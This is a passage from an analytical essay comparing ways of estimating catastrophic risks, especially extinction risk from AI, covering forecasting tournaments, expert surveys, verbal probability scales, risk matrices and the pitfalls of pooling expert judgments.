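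Paying people for accuracy is difficult when the outcome is extinction in 2100. The organisers could reward accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years, and they also paid participants for persuading others. For the long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn money by predicting one another's answers. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-wrote, argues for this method on the grounds that a forecaster who expects the others to think carefully will do best by thinking carefully too. An obvious weakness is that forecasters who all expect the same mistake earn money for making it.

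For each hazard the question was the same: how likely was it to cause human extinction by 2100? Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The medians were:

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

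The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from any cause at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. Superforecasters gave natural hazards such as asteroids roughly a tenth of the probability they gave nuclear war.

The first two rows are the best evidence in this section for the value of numerical comparison. The two groups disagreed widely about how dangerous the century is, but both rated the risk from AI at about five times the risk from nuclear war. Somebody who didn't know which group to trust could still use that ratio. The 2008 respondents gave the same ratio, though this may be a coincidence, since they were a different kind of panel and their figures were much higher.

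The third row doesn't fit the pattern. Superforecasters thought AI was 38 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, while experts thought it was only three times as likely. Superforecasters ranked nuclear war second, but experts ranked engineered pathogens second. The ranking also holds only for extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill more than 10% of humanity.

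"One panel" also strictly describes only the superforecasters' column, where a single group supplied every figure. In the domain experts' column, each figure comes from specialists in that hazard, so AI researchers supplied the 3% and nuclear specialists the 0.55%. If specialists in other fields are also unusually worried about their own hazards, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect AI researchers are, every figure in that column may be too high, possibly by different factors. The superforecasters' column is therefore better for comparing hazards, even for a reader who thinks the experts know more about each one.

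Asking the same people about every risk also helps because each person's general pessimism partly cancels out of the ratios between their estimates. Some people appear to be more pessimistic than others about catastrophic risks in general. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks.

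Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found, in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that four months of argument left both groups roughly where they had started, and that the groups disagreed most about AI. Track records don't show which group is right either, because the institute's later review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. A defender of numbers can fairly say that the tournament at least measured the disagreement, which on AI is a factor of eight, but it did not produce an agreed figure for AI to put beside nuclear war.

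### From a risk table to priorities

Suppose a foundation accepts Ord's figures and wants to spend a fixed sum where it will reduce danger most. The best choice depends on both the size of each risk and the proportion of it that the money would remove. AI has the largest figure, but the money might still reduce danger more if spent on another risk.

If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe and the money would remove a fraction *f* of it, the gain is *p* × *f*. Suppose the money would remove a thousandth of the risk from AI and a hundredth of the risk from engineered pandemics.

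| | AI | Engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe (*p*) | 10% | 3.3% |
| Fraction the money removes (*f*) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Gain, in percentage points (*p* × *f*) | 0.01 | 0.033 |

The money removes more than three times as much risk if it goes to pandemics, even though they are the smaller risk. An adviser working in words could truthfully say that AI is the graver danger but that pandemics are easier to do something about, and the foundation still wouldn't know where to send the money. With numbers, it can work out how much easier the pandemic work has to be. Since an AI catastrophe is three times as probable, the money has to remove more than three times as large a fraction of the pandemic risk for pandemics to be the better choice. In this example it removes ten times as large a fraction.

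The fraction *f* depends partly on how neglected a field is. The first few million dollars in a field usually pay for the most useful work, so a given sum tends to achieve more where others have spent little. In an invented example, the world spends $100 million a year on AI safety and $10 million on preventing engineered pandemics, and each 1% added to spending in either field removes about one part in 1,000 of that field's risk. The foundation's $1 million would add 1% to spending on AI safety and remove about one part in 1,000 of the risk, or add 10% to spending on pandemics and remove about one part in 100. These are the fractions in the table, and they differ only because of neglect, since the example makes neither problem inherently easier to solve. Giving the neglected field a bonus after estimating *f* for the next million dollars would therefore count neglect twice.

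The probabilities are still useful in this calculation. To match the gain from pandemic work, the same million dollars would have to remove a third of the 0.1% risk from nuclear war, or 0.033 percentage points. Even eliminating the asteroid risk would fall short, since the entire risk is only 0.0001%. A foundation with these beliefs can drop asteroids from its list without knowing what it costs to deflect one. On its own, a risk table seems able only to set an upper limit on what spending on each hazard could achieve, but for small risks that limit can be enough to rule a hazard out.

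For the large risks, the answer depends mostly on *f*, which is usually harder to estimate than *p*. Forecasters can consult surveys and tournaments to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is, but none of the three tables above shows how much a million dollars would reduce that risk. The foundation's result is also sensitive to errors in the estimates. If Ord's figure for AI is three times too low, as he says it easily could be, the gain from AI work rises to 0.03 percentage points and pandemic work's lead almost disappears. If the guess about *f* for AI is also too low by a factor of two, AI work comes out well ahead.

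*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* applies the table to the seven problems that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours recommended working on in 2020, which included AI, biological risks, nuclear security and extreme climate change. Compared with his estimate for nuclear war, Ord's estimate is 33 times as high for unforeseen risks and 20 times as high for other risks of human origin. Taken at face value, this suggests that some people should move out of nuclear security. But *f* for direct work on unforeseen risks is close to zero, because nobody can design a safeguard against a danger that nobody has thought of. The post suggests more weight on broad work that might help against many kinds of danger, such as improving how institutions make decisions. It offers this only as a question to consider, since Ord's estimates cover the size of each risk and not how tractable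 or neglected it is.

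## The case for combining and ranking without probabilities

People who distrust probabilities of AI catastrophe can still be more precise than "a serious risk". They can agree in advance what each word means, as climate scientists and intelligence analysts do, or they can rank hazards without claiming to know how much greater one risk is than another. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, grants that expert opinion may be the best evidence available on AI, but points out that analysts can ask experts for things other than probabilities.

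### Words with agreed ranges

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, ties each of its likelihood phrases to a range of probabilities. "Likely" means more than 66%, "very likely" more than 90%, "unlikely" less than 33%, "very unlikely" less than 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" less than 1%. US intelligence agencies use a different list of seven phrases, set out in the directive ICD 203, in which "very unlikely" means 5–20% and "likely" means 55–80%. In the earlier example, the editor's assistants translated the same three phrases differently. They would not have needed to translate them if the experts had chosen from a list like this.

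But readers also have to know the ranges. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports, including a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the analysts had in mind. Some saw only the words. Others could click on a link to the official table, or hover over the phrase to see its range. The last group saw the range in brackets beside the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

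The researchers scored how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% shared 10 percentage points with the official 5–20%. The two ranges together span 19 points, from 1% to 20%, so the score was 10/19, or 53%. The average score was 32% for people who saw only words and 66% for those who saw the numbers in brackets. The link and the hover text raised the average only to 39% and 40%, partly because about half the people in those groups never used them.

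The 32% figure understates how well the words work without numbers, because a person can lose points just for giving a wider or narrower range than the official one. Without numbers, 59% of best estimates still fell inside the official range, compared with 82% when the numbers were in brackets. But people varied much more in how they read "unlikely" than in how they read "likely", which is a drawback for catastrophic risks because most forecasts of them are on the unlikely side.

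The method does work by bringing numbers back. The only format that helped much put percentages in the sentence, and a panel that reports "very unlikely (5–20%)" has reported a numerical range. But giving a range requires less of an expert than giving a single figure.

The bands are a bigger problem for catastrophic risks because the lowest ones are too wide. The table gives the closest phrase on each list for some of the estimates from the previous section.

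| Estimate | Probability | IPCC phrase | US intelligence phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe from AI | 10% | unlikely | very unlikely |
| Tournament experts, extinction from AI | 3% | very unlikely | almost no chance |
| Superforecasters, extinction from AI | 0.38% | exceptionally unlikely | almost no chance |
| Superforecasters, extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | exceptionally unlikely | almost no chance |
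| Ord, existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet | 0.0001% | exceptionally unlikely | almost no chance |

Four of the five estimates fall under the same phrase on the intelligence list, although the largest of the four is 30,000 times the smallest. A panel could add phrases for one in a thousand and one in a million, but these would be little more than substitutes for the numbers, and Wintle and colleagues warn that people may struggle to remember or tell apart more than seven phrases.

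### Membership functions

Official ranges have sharp cutoffs. On the intelligence list, "very unlikely" fits 19% but not 21%, whereas in ordinary speech a phrase stops fitting gradually. A membership function describes this gradual change by scoring how well the phrase fits each probability, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

Suppose someone thinks that "unlikely" means a probability between 5% and 40%, ideally 20%. The simplest membership function is a triangle that rises from 0 at 5% to 1 at 20% and falls back to 0 at 40%, so a probability of 30% scores 0.5. Wintle and colleagues collected answers of this kind from 809 people, averaged the triangles for each phrase, and put the boundary between neighbouring phrases where the averaged curves cross. The resulting scale is based on how readers use the words.

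An analyst could in principle pool experts' opinions by averaging their curves, which would preserve some of the vagueness that a single percentage hides. But somebody has to supply numbers to draw the curves, so this is another compromise with numbers rather than a way to avoid them. The method would also need smaller intervals for AI. Wintle and colleagues averaged the curves at every five percentage points, and every estimate in the table except Ord's 10% falls between the first two points.

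### Order without probabilities

A panel that only wants an order can drop percentages altogether. Each expert can put each hazard into an agreed category, and the panel can report the median category. Alternatively, the organisers can present the hazards two at a time and ask which is more dangerous. Such pairwise questions are easy to understand, but there are a lot of them (33 hazards make 528 pairs), and the majority answers may not produce an order at all. Suppose three experts rank the hazards like this, from most to least dangerous:

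- AI, pandemics, nuclear war
- pandemics, nuclear war, AI
- nuclear war, AI, pandemics

Two of the three experts rank AI above pandemics, two rank pandemics above nuclear war, and two rank nuclear war above AI. The majority ranking is circular, even though each expert's own ranking is consistent.

Severity scales avoid circular rankings by giving every hazard a score. The best-known example is the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), which covered 33 risks. In August and September 2025, 1,105 people from business, universities, governments and other organisations rated the severity of at least one risk over the next two or ten years from 1 to 7. The Forum ranked the risks by their average scores. The survey also asked people to name the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026.

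| Risk | Named as likeliest crisis of 2026 | Severity rank, two years | Severity rank, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 4% (8th) | 30th | 5th |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 1% | 28th | 20th |
| Infectious diseases | 1% | 27th | 22nd |

AI rose further than any other risk between the two-year and ten-year lists. The survey therefore showed a clear difference between near-term and long-term worries without asking respondents for probabilities.

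The ranks are harder to interpret. The survey asked about "likely impact (severity)", which combines the chance of harm with its size. A respondent who thought that AI had a 1% chance of killing everybody, and would otherwise do little damage, had no obvious score to give. AI's eighth place for 2026 also seems inconsistent with its thirtieth place over two years, perhaps partly because the 2026 question recorded only each person's first choice. About fifty people out of 1,302 were therefore enough to put AI in the top ten.

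The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranked so low in the two-year outlook because respondents either considered its harms distant or counted them under other risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. In the second case, AI's rank depends on how the organisers divided up the list. Asking for percentages on the same list would have the same problem.

### What step numbers lose

Averaging scores on a severity scale treats every step as equal in size, so going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 6 to 7. This can rank hazards in the wrong order. On a five-step scale, for example, 1 might mean fewer than 100 deaths, 3 between 10,000 and a million, and 5 more than 100 million. Suppose ten experts all give the first hazard a 3, while six give the second a 1 and four give it a 5. The second hazard averages 2.6, so the first ranks higher. But if the panel averaged deaths instead,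 the first hazard would come to at most a million and the second to at least 40 million. The median makes no assumption about step size, but it still ranks the first hazard higher, because it scores the second a 1 and ignores the four experts who chose 5.

Many organisations combine two such scales in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a priority level, which users often calculate by multiplying the two step numbers. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can give a smaller risk the higher rating. This can happen, for example, in a matrix with likelihood steps of under 1%, 1–10% and over 10%, and severity steps of under 1,000 deaths, 1,000 to a million, and over a million.

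| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 11% (step 3) | 9% (step 2) |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,100 (step 2) | 900,000 (step 2) |
| Matrix score | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Expected deaths (probability × deaths) | 121 | 81,000 |

Hazard A gets the higher score, although hazard B's expected death toll is about 670 times as large. The matrix exaggerates the small difference in probability, which crosses a boundary between steps, and does not reflect the huge difference in deaths because both death tolls fall within one step.

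Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. They do worst when the more likely hazards are less severe. Cox calls them "worse than useless" in that case, because they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Catastrophic hazards often follow this pattern. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research organisation RAND for the US government, estimates that an asteroid big enough to devastate a city strikes about once a century, and one big enough to devastate the planet about once in ten million years.

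*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) draws on Cox's work to argue for fully quantitative assessment. But that requires good estimates, and a panel with no basis for telling 9% from 11% doesn't gain one by abandoning the matrix. A matrix is also reliable when one hazard falls in a higher category than another on both scales, because that hazard is both likelier and worse and can be ranked first without numbers. AI and nuclear war don't seem to fit this case, since respondents in the 2008 Oxford survey thought nuclear war was likelier to kill a million people and AI was likelier to kill everyone.

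### How two governments place AI

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an official assessment of the likelihood and impact of the most serious risks to the country. The 2025 register has a risk matrix and a separate part on chronic risks, which are longer-term problems. The minister Dan Jarvis confirmed in a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), that AI belongs to the chronic group. The 2025 edition therefore seems not to place AI as a whole on the matrix, where a reader could compare it with, say, a terrorist attack.

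A companion document, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), covers 26 chronic risks under seven themes. It groups the effects of AI with cyber threats and the dominance of global technology companies. AI also affects the acute risks on the register. Defence Online (2026) reports that the July 2026 edition added seven risks, including several cyber threats, while AI was making cyber attacks more sophisticated and more common. As in the World Economic Forum's survey, some of the danger from AI may be counted under other headings.

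RAND's report, by Willis and colleagues, covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They give figures for some of these. They estimate that a supervolcano erupts about once every 15,000 years, and put the chance of warming above 4°C at under 1%. For nuclear war this century, they report that published estimates range from negligible to more than 80%. They give no figure for AI and call the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain".

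They give two reasons for this choice. First, they would have little confidence in a probability from any source for a risk as new as AI, and they doubt that careful questioning of experts would solve the problem. Second, they argue that the six hazards differ so much in their underlying processes and evidence that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead, they ask the same questions about each hazard: how it could unfold, what it could do to people, societies and ecosystems, what might reduce it, and how good the evidence is. They then chart the hazards by the geographical reach of their consequences and the quality of the evidence.

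This yields advice without a ranking. Willis and colleagues recommend detailed plans for hazards where the evidence is adequate, and research and adaptable strategies where it is not. A government can act on that without knowing whether AI is more dangerous than a pandemic. But the advice would be little help to the foundation in the previous section, which has a fixed sum to divide between the two. Readers may also take "deeply uncertain" to mean "improbable". Willis and colleagues warn in a footnote that low confidence in an estimate is not the same as low probability.

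### AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war

The one-sentence statement that AI scientists signed in 2023 makes an even weaker comparison. It places AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", as quoted in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, but doesn't rank them. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction can sign it, as can someone who thinks the chance is 50% or someone who worries more about nuclear war.

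Leaving out probabilities is a strength in a public appeal. The signatories could agree that governments should take the subject seriously without first settling a disagreement over probabilities that participants in the 2022 tournament failed to resolve in months of argument.

The statement doesn't indicate how much money or political effort AI deserves compared with the other two dangers. The number of signatures doesn't measure the size of the risk either, because every signature counts the same whether the signer is mildly concerned or terrified, and people who disagree don't sign.

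### A severity scale with probabilities on it

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published by Saeri, Graham and colleagues in June 2026, combines a severity scale with probabilities. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI, ranging from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For most questions, the experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk varied from 34 to 163.

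The severity scale has five steps: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The researchers described each step for ten kinds of harm. For physical harm, "substantial" means 1 to 99 deaths, "severe" means up to a million and "catastrophic" means more than a million. A financial loss of $100 billion or more is catastrophic, and damage to democracy is catastrophic if it amounts to global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule.

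Experts spread 100 percentage points over all five steps, so a person who expected moderate harm but feared something much worse could put 60 points on "substantial" and 15 on "catastrophic". Their estimates covered the next five years under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks, and in "pragmatic mitigations" they take cost-effective ones.

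Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
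| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

With pragmatic mitigations, the chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. It was at least 5% for all 24 risks. The experts considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and mostly assigned responsibility for reducing the risks to governments, regulators and general-purpose AI developers.

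The probabilities in the table separate risks that have nearly equal severity scores. The top three risks are tied on average severity and false information is only 0.05 behind, yet the experts thought dangerous capabilities much more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe. The confidence intervals overlap, though, so the order of the five risks is uncertain. The ranking also changed when Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this simple vote, although it was twentieth by severity.

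Adding up the 18 probabilities would be a mistake. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon would fit under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

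They also warn that harms on the same step of the scale may not be equally bad. Permanent authoritarian rule, they suggest, might belong on the step with more than 100 million deaths rather than the one with a million. Two experts who each put 15 points on "catastrophic" could have had different disasters in mind, one a financial loss of $100 billion and the other a million deaths. The scale also has a gap between "severe" financial losses, which stop at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which start at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion falls on neither step. The gap appeared after a pilot test, when the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion because some of the harms already cost more than that every year.

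## The case that pooled figures inherit the differences among their inputs

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nobody has a sound basis for a probability of extinction from AI, and that averaging several unsound numbers doesn't produce a sound one. They can think of only three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. The answer might vary by 20% depending on which drivers count as similar. For extinction from AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose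 control of it.

Another way to estimate a probability is to reason from a model of how the world works. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two in three, because he knows the man is hunting for a jewel hidden in one of six busts and assumes the rest of the man's behaviour is predictable. The closest equivalents for AI estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need, usually by assuming it needs about as much as a brain and then guessing how much a brain uses. Even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control the system.

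The last is to point to a track record and ask for trust. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a track record can show who is good at judging tiny probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never forecasts below 1%. Each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. To be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score, two standard scoring formulas. So many are needed because the forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly, while luck moves both scores a lot.

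Much of this difficulty comes from giving the forecasters different events. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and by the same kind of calculation they would need roughly a hundred thousand questions. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough, which is a lot for one tournament but not hopeless. Narayanan and Kapoor's other point about track records is harder to answer. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody would believe it, because skill at predicting elections isn't evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. They think AI catastrophe is nearly as different from anything forecasters have shown they can predict.

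Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push small probabilities up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster does best to answer towards the top of her range. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. She gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, about 3.4%, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the median of 0.1% may be closer to what people mean by a belief. This complaint is weak if the number is meant as a betting price, because the mean is then the correct price. It does show that two people with the same doubts could report figures 34 times apart, if one gives the mean and the other the median.

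### Experts with different models of the world

By the 1990s, climate researchers were debating whether to combine experts' judgments. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments*, warned against combining experts who hold different models of the world, and Morgan gives the same warning in his talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*. Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has interviewed experts on global warming, forests and the cost of small nuclear reactors. He generally prefers to show the range of their judgments, because a combined distribution may not represent what any of them thinks. He doesn't oppose pooling in every case, though. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, the journal article behind the talk, discusses when combining judgments makes sense and when it doesn't.

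Suppose half of a panel thinks that AI systems will remain tools and puts the risk of extinction at 0.1%. The other half thinks that AI systems will pursue goals of their own and puts the risk at 40%. The mean is about 20%, which nobody on the panel believes. The first group might recommend ordinary product regulation and the second a halt to development, and a policy designed for a 20% risk might be wrong whichever group is right.

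Counting the people in each camp doesn't show which camp is right. Morgan chooses experts to cover every major school of thought rather than to form a representative sample, so the size of each camp on such a panel depends on the recruiter's choices.

Morgan is firmest about judgments that will feed into a non-linear model, in which the output doesn't change in proportion to the input. A simple epidemic model is non-linear. Suppose one expert thinks each person infected with a new virus will pass it to 0.8 others, so that outbreaks die out, and another thinks the number is 2, so that about 80% of the population is eventually infected. If the input is the average, 1.4, the model predicts that about half the population will catch the virus, which is far from what either expert expects.

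The alternative is to keep the judgments separate and work out what each implies for the decision, as *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold* suggests doing with expert judgments on river restoration. A government could do the same with the two camps on AI and look for measures that make sense to both. This works well when such measures exist, but it gives no answer when one camp wants to halt development and the other thinks a halt would be pointless.

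### Three wordings in one survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, regularly surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of the October 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but the results were not yet available when it wrote the *FAQ* about its methods.

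Each participant in 2023 received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What might cause that outcome | Median | Mean | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

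Losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could ruin humanity, so the second probability should not be higher than the first, but it was higher on all three measures. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but random allocation should have made the groups similar. Perhaps the second question drew higher estimates because it described how things could go wrong. Adding a deadline lowered the mean, as it should.

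The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect, though. People like round numbers, so presumably few of them answered 6% or 8%. If 47% of a group say 10% or more, the median can stay at 5%, but if 51% do, it jumps to 10%, so a difference of four people in a hundred was enough to double the headline figure.

All participants also divided 100 percentage points among five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The worst of the five, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. That mean is well below the three means in the table, even though participants had to assume that such AI would exist. Having to leave room for four other outcomes probably lowered their answers.

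Wording made much more difference to dates. Grace and colleagues asked some participants when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The pooled forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, though the two questions look almost equivalent. For tasks, the 50% point was 34 years away among people who gave probabilities for fixed years, and 17 years away among those who gave years for fixed probabilities. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) write in their preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, that they didn't know which of these formats was more accurate, and weighted them equally. A different weighting of the same answers would have changed the headline date.

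A question's title can also differ from its small print. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters gave it a combined probability of 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the small print defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought too narrow to matter much for policy.

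### Percentages and odds

Most surveys ask for a percentage, and that format may itself inflate estimates of small probabilities. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this on college graduates. Some of them saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower this way. A fall of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

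If AI researchers are equally sensitive to format, the survey's 5% means very little. AI Impacts has several replies. A researcher who believes in a risk of 0.0001% and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, so it is hard to see why she would type 5. Many respondents gave answers well above 10%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express one in a million. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI, and so had probably met other small probabilities, gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who hadn't. AI Impacts adds that only one experiment has found this effect of format, and that nobody knows which format gives better answers.

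These are good reasons to think AI researchers' estimates would move less than the graduates' did, but they don't make the percentage format neutral. Morgan warns about anchoring, in which people start from one value and don't adjust far enough from it. An example about lightning could anchor people on tiny numbers, just as a box marked "%" could anchor them on whole numbers. Pooling can't remove this error, because everyone who fills in the same form is exposed to it.

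### Fifty deaths, a million deaths, a tenth of humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now regularly surveys a group it calls the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of a round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. These are some of the median experts' answers:

| Outcome | Probability by 2050 |
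|---|---|
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% |
| An AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity, if AI progress is rapid | 5% |
| An AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity, if AI progress is slow | 1% |

Every row uses the same panel and end date. The probability falls from 62% to 5% or less because the death toll required rises from 50 to roughly 800 million. An article could accurately describe either the first or the last row as experts' "probability of an AI disaster."

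LEAP is harder to compare with the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, because more things differ. The Delphi experts gave "dangerous capabilities" alone a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, and "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. LEAP asked its experts about all AI-driven events together, and 50 deaths were enough for an event to count, so their figure ought to be higher, but it seems to be lower. They gave a 62% chance of a major event by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031, which implies a chance of about 16% by 2031.

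Part of the explanation may be that LEAP asked about an event, while the Delphi scale also covers losses that build up gradually. Ordinary crime could come close to the threshold on its own. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the LEAP experts gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more by 2031 if AI progress is rapid. The Delphi scale also includes harms such as the collapse of democracy, and the panels were different. The published figures don't show how much each difference matters.

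Risk estimates depend on the scenario as well as the threshold. In LEAP's slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in its rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Suppose two experts accept the panel's risk estimates of 1% for the slow scenario and 5% for the rapid one, and ignore anything in between. If one expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the other gives it 80%, their overall risk estimates are 1.8% and 4.2%. They agree on how dangerous each scenario would be, but a questionnaire that collected only their totals would record a disagreement about danger.

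Forecasters also have to guess how people will respond. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that asteroid risk has a natural baseline, which is what would happen if nobody tried to deflect one. AI has no such baseline because it wouldn't exist without human effort, and making a system do what its owner wants is part of making a good product. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here, which goes too far, since a questionnaire can describe a scenario. But a scenario can't settle everything, and LEAP's forecasters still disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

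### Who is on the panel

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine of them, described as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and related fields, agreed to share their answers publicly. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and all of them between 5% and 95%.

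AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% for nearly the same outcome within 100 years. The summit question covered every cause, not only AI, but that probably explains little of the fivefold gap. As the organisers acknowledged, most people who go to a summit on existential risk have already decided that such risks deserve their attention.

The summit's respondents didn't all answer the same question, either. One put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans like today's no longer existed. A third wondered how much control most people have over their lives now. A median of their answers combines at least three ideas of what "disempowerment" means.

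Panels that look alike can also disagree. Grace and colleagues mention a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at two of the leading AI conferences. Those researchers gave a median probability of 2% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, while AI Impacts' own surveys found a median of 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

Chance also affects the medians of small panels. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI was 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10%. A group of 15 specialists in existential risk had a median of 4.75%, with an interval of 1.9% to 14%. These intervals overlap so much that the difference between the two medians may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters, whose interval of 0.10% to 0.75% overlaps only slightly with the AI experts'.

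### Lists and headlines

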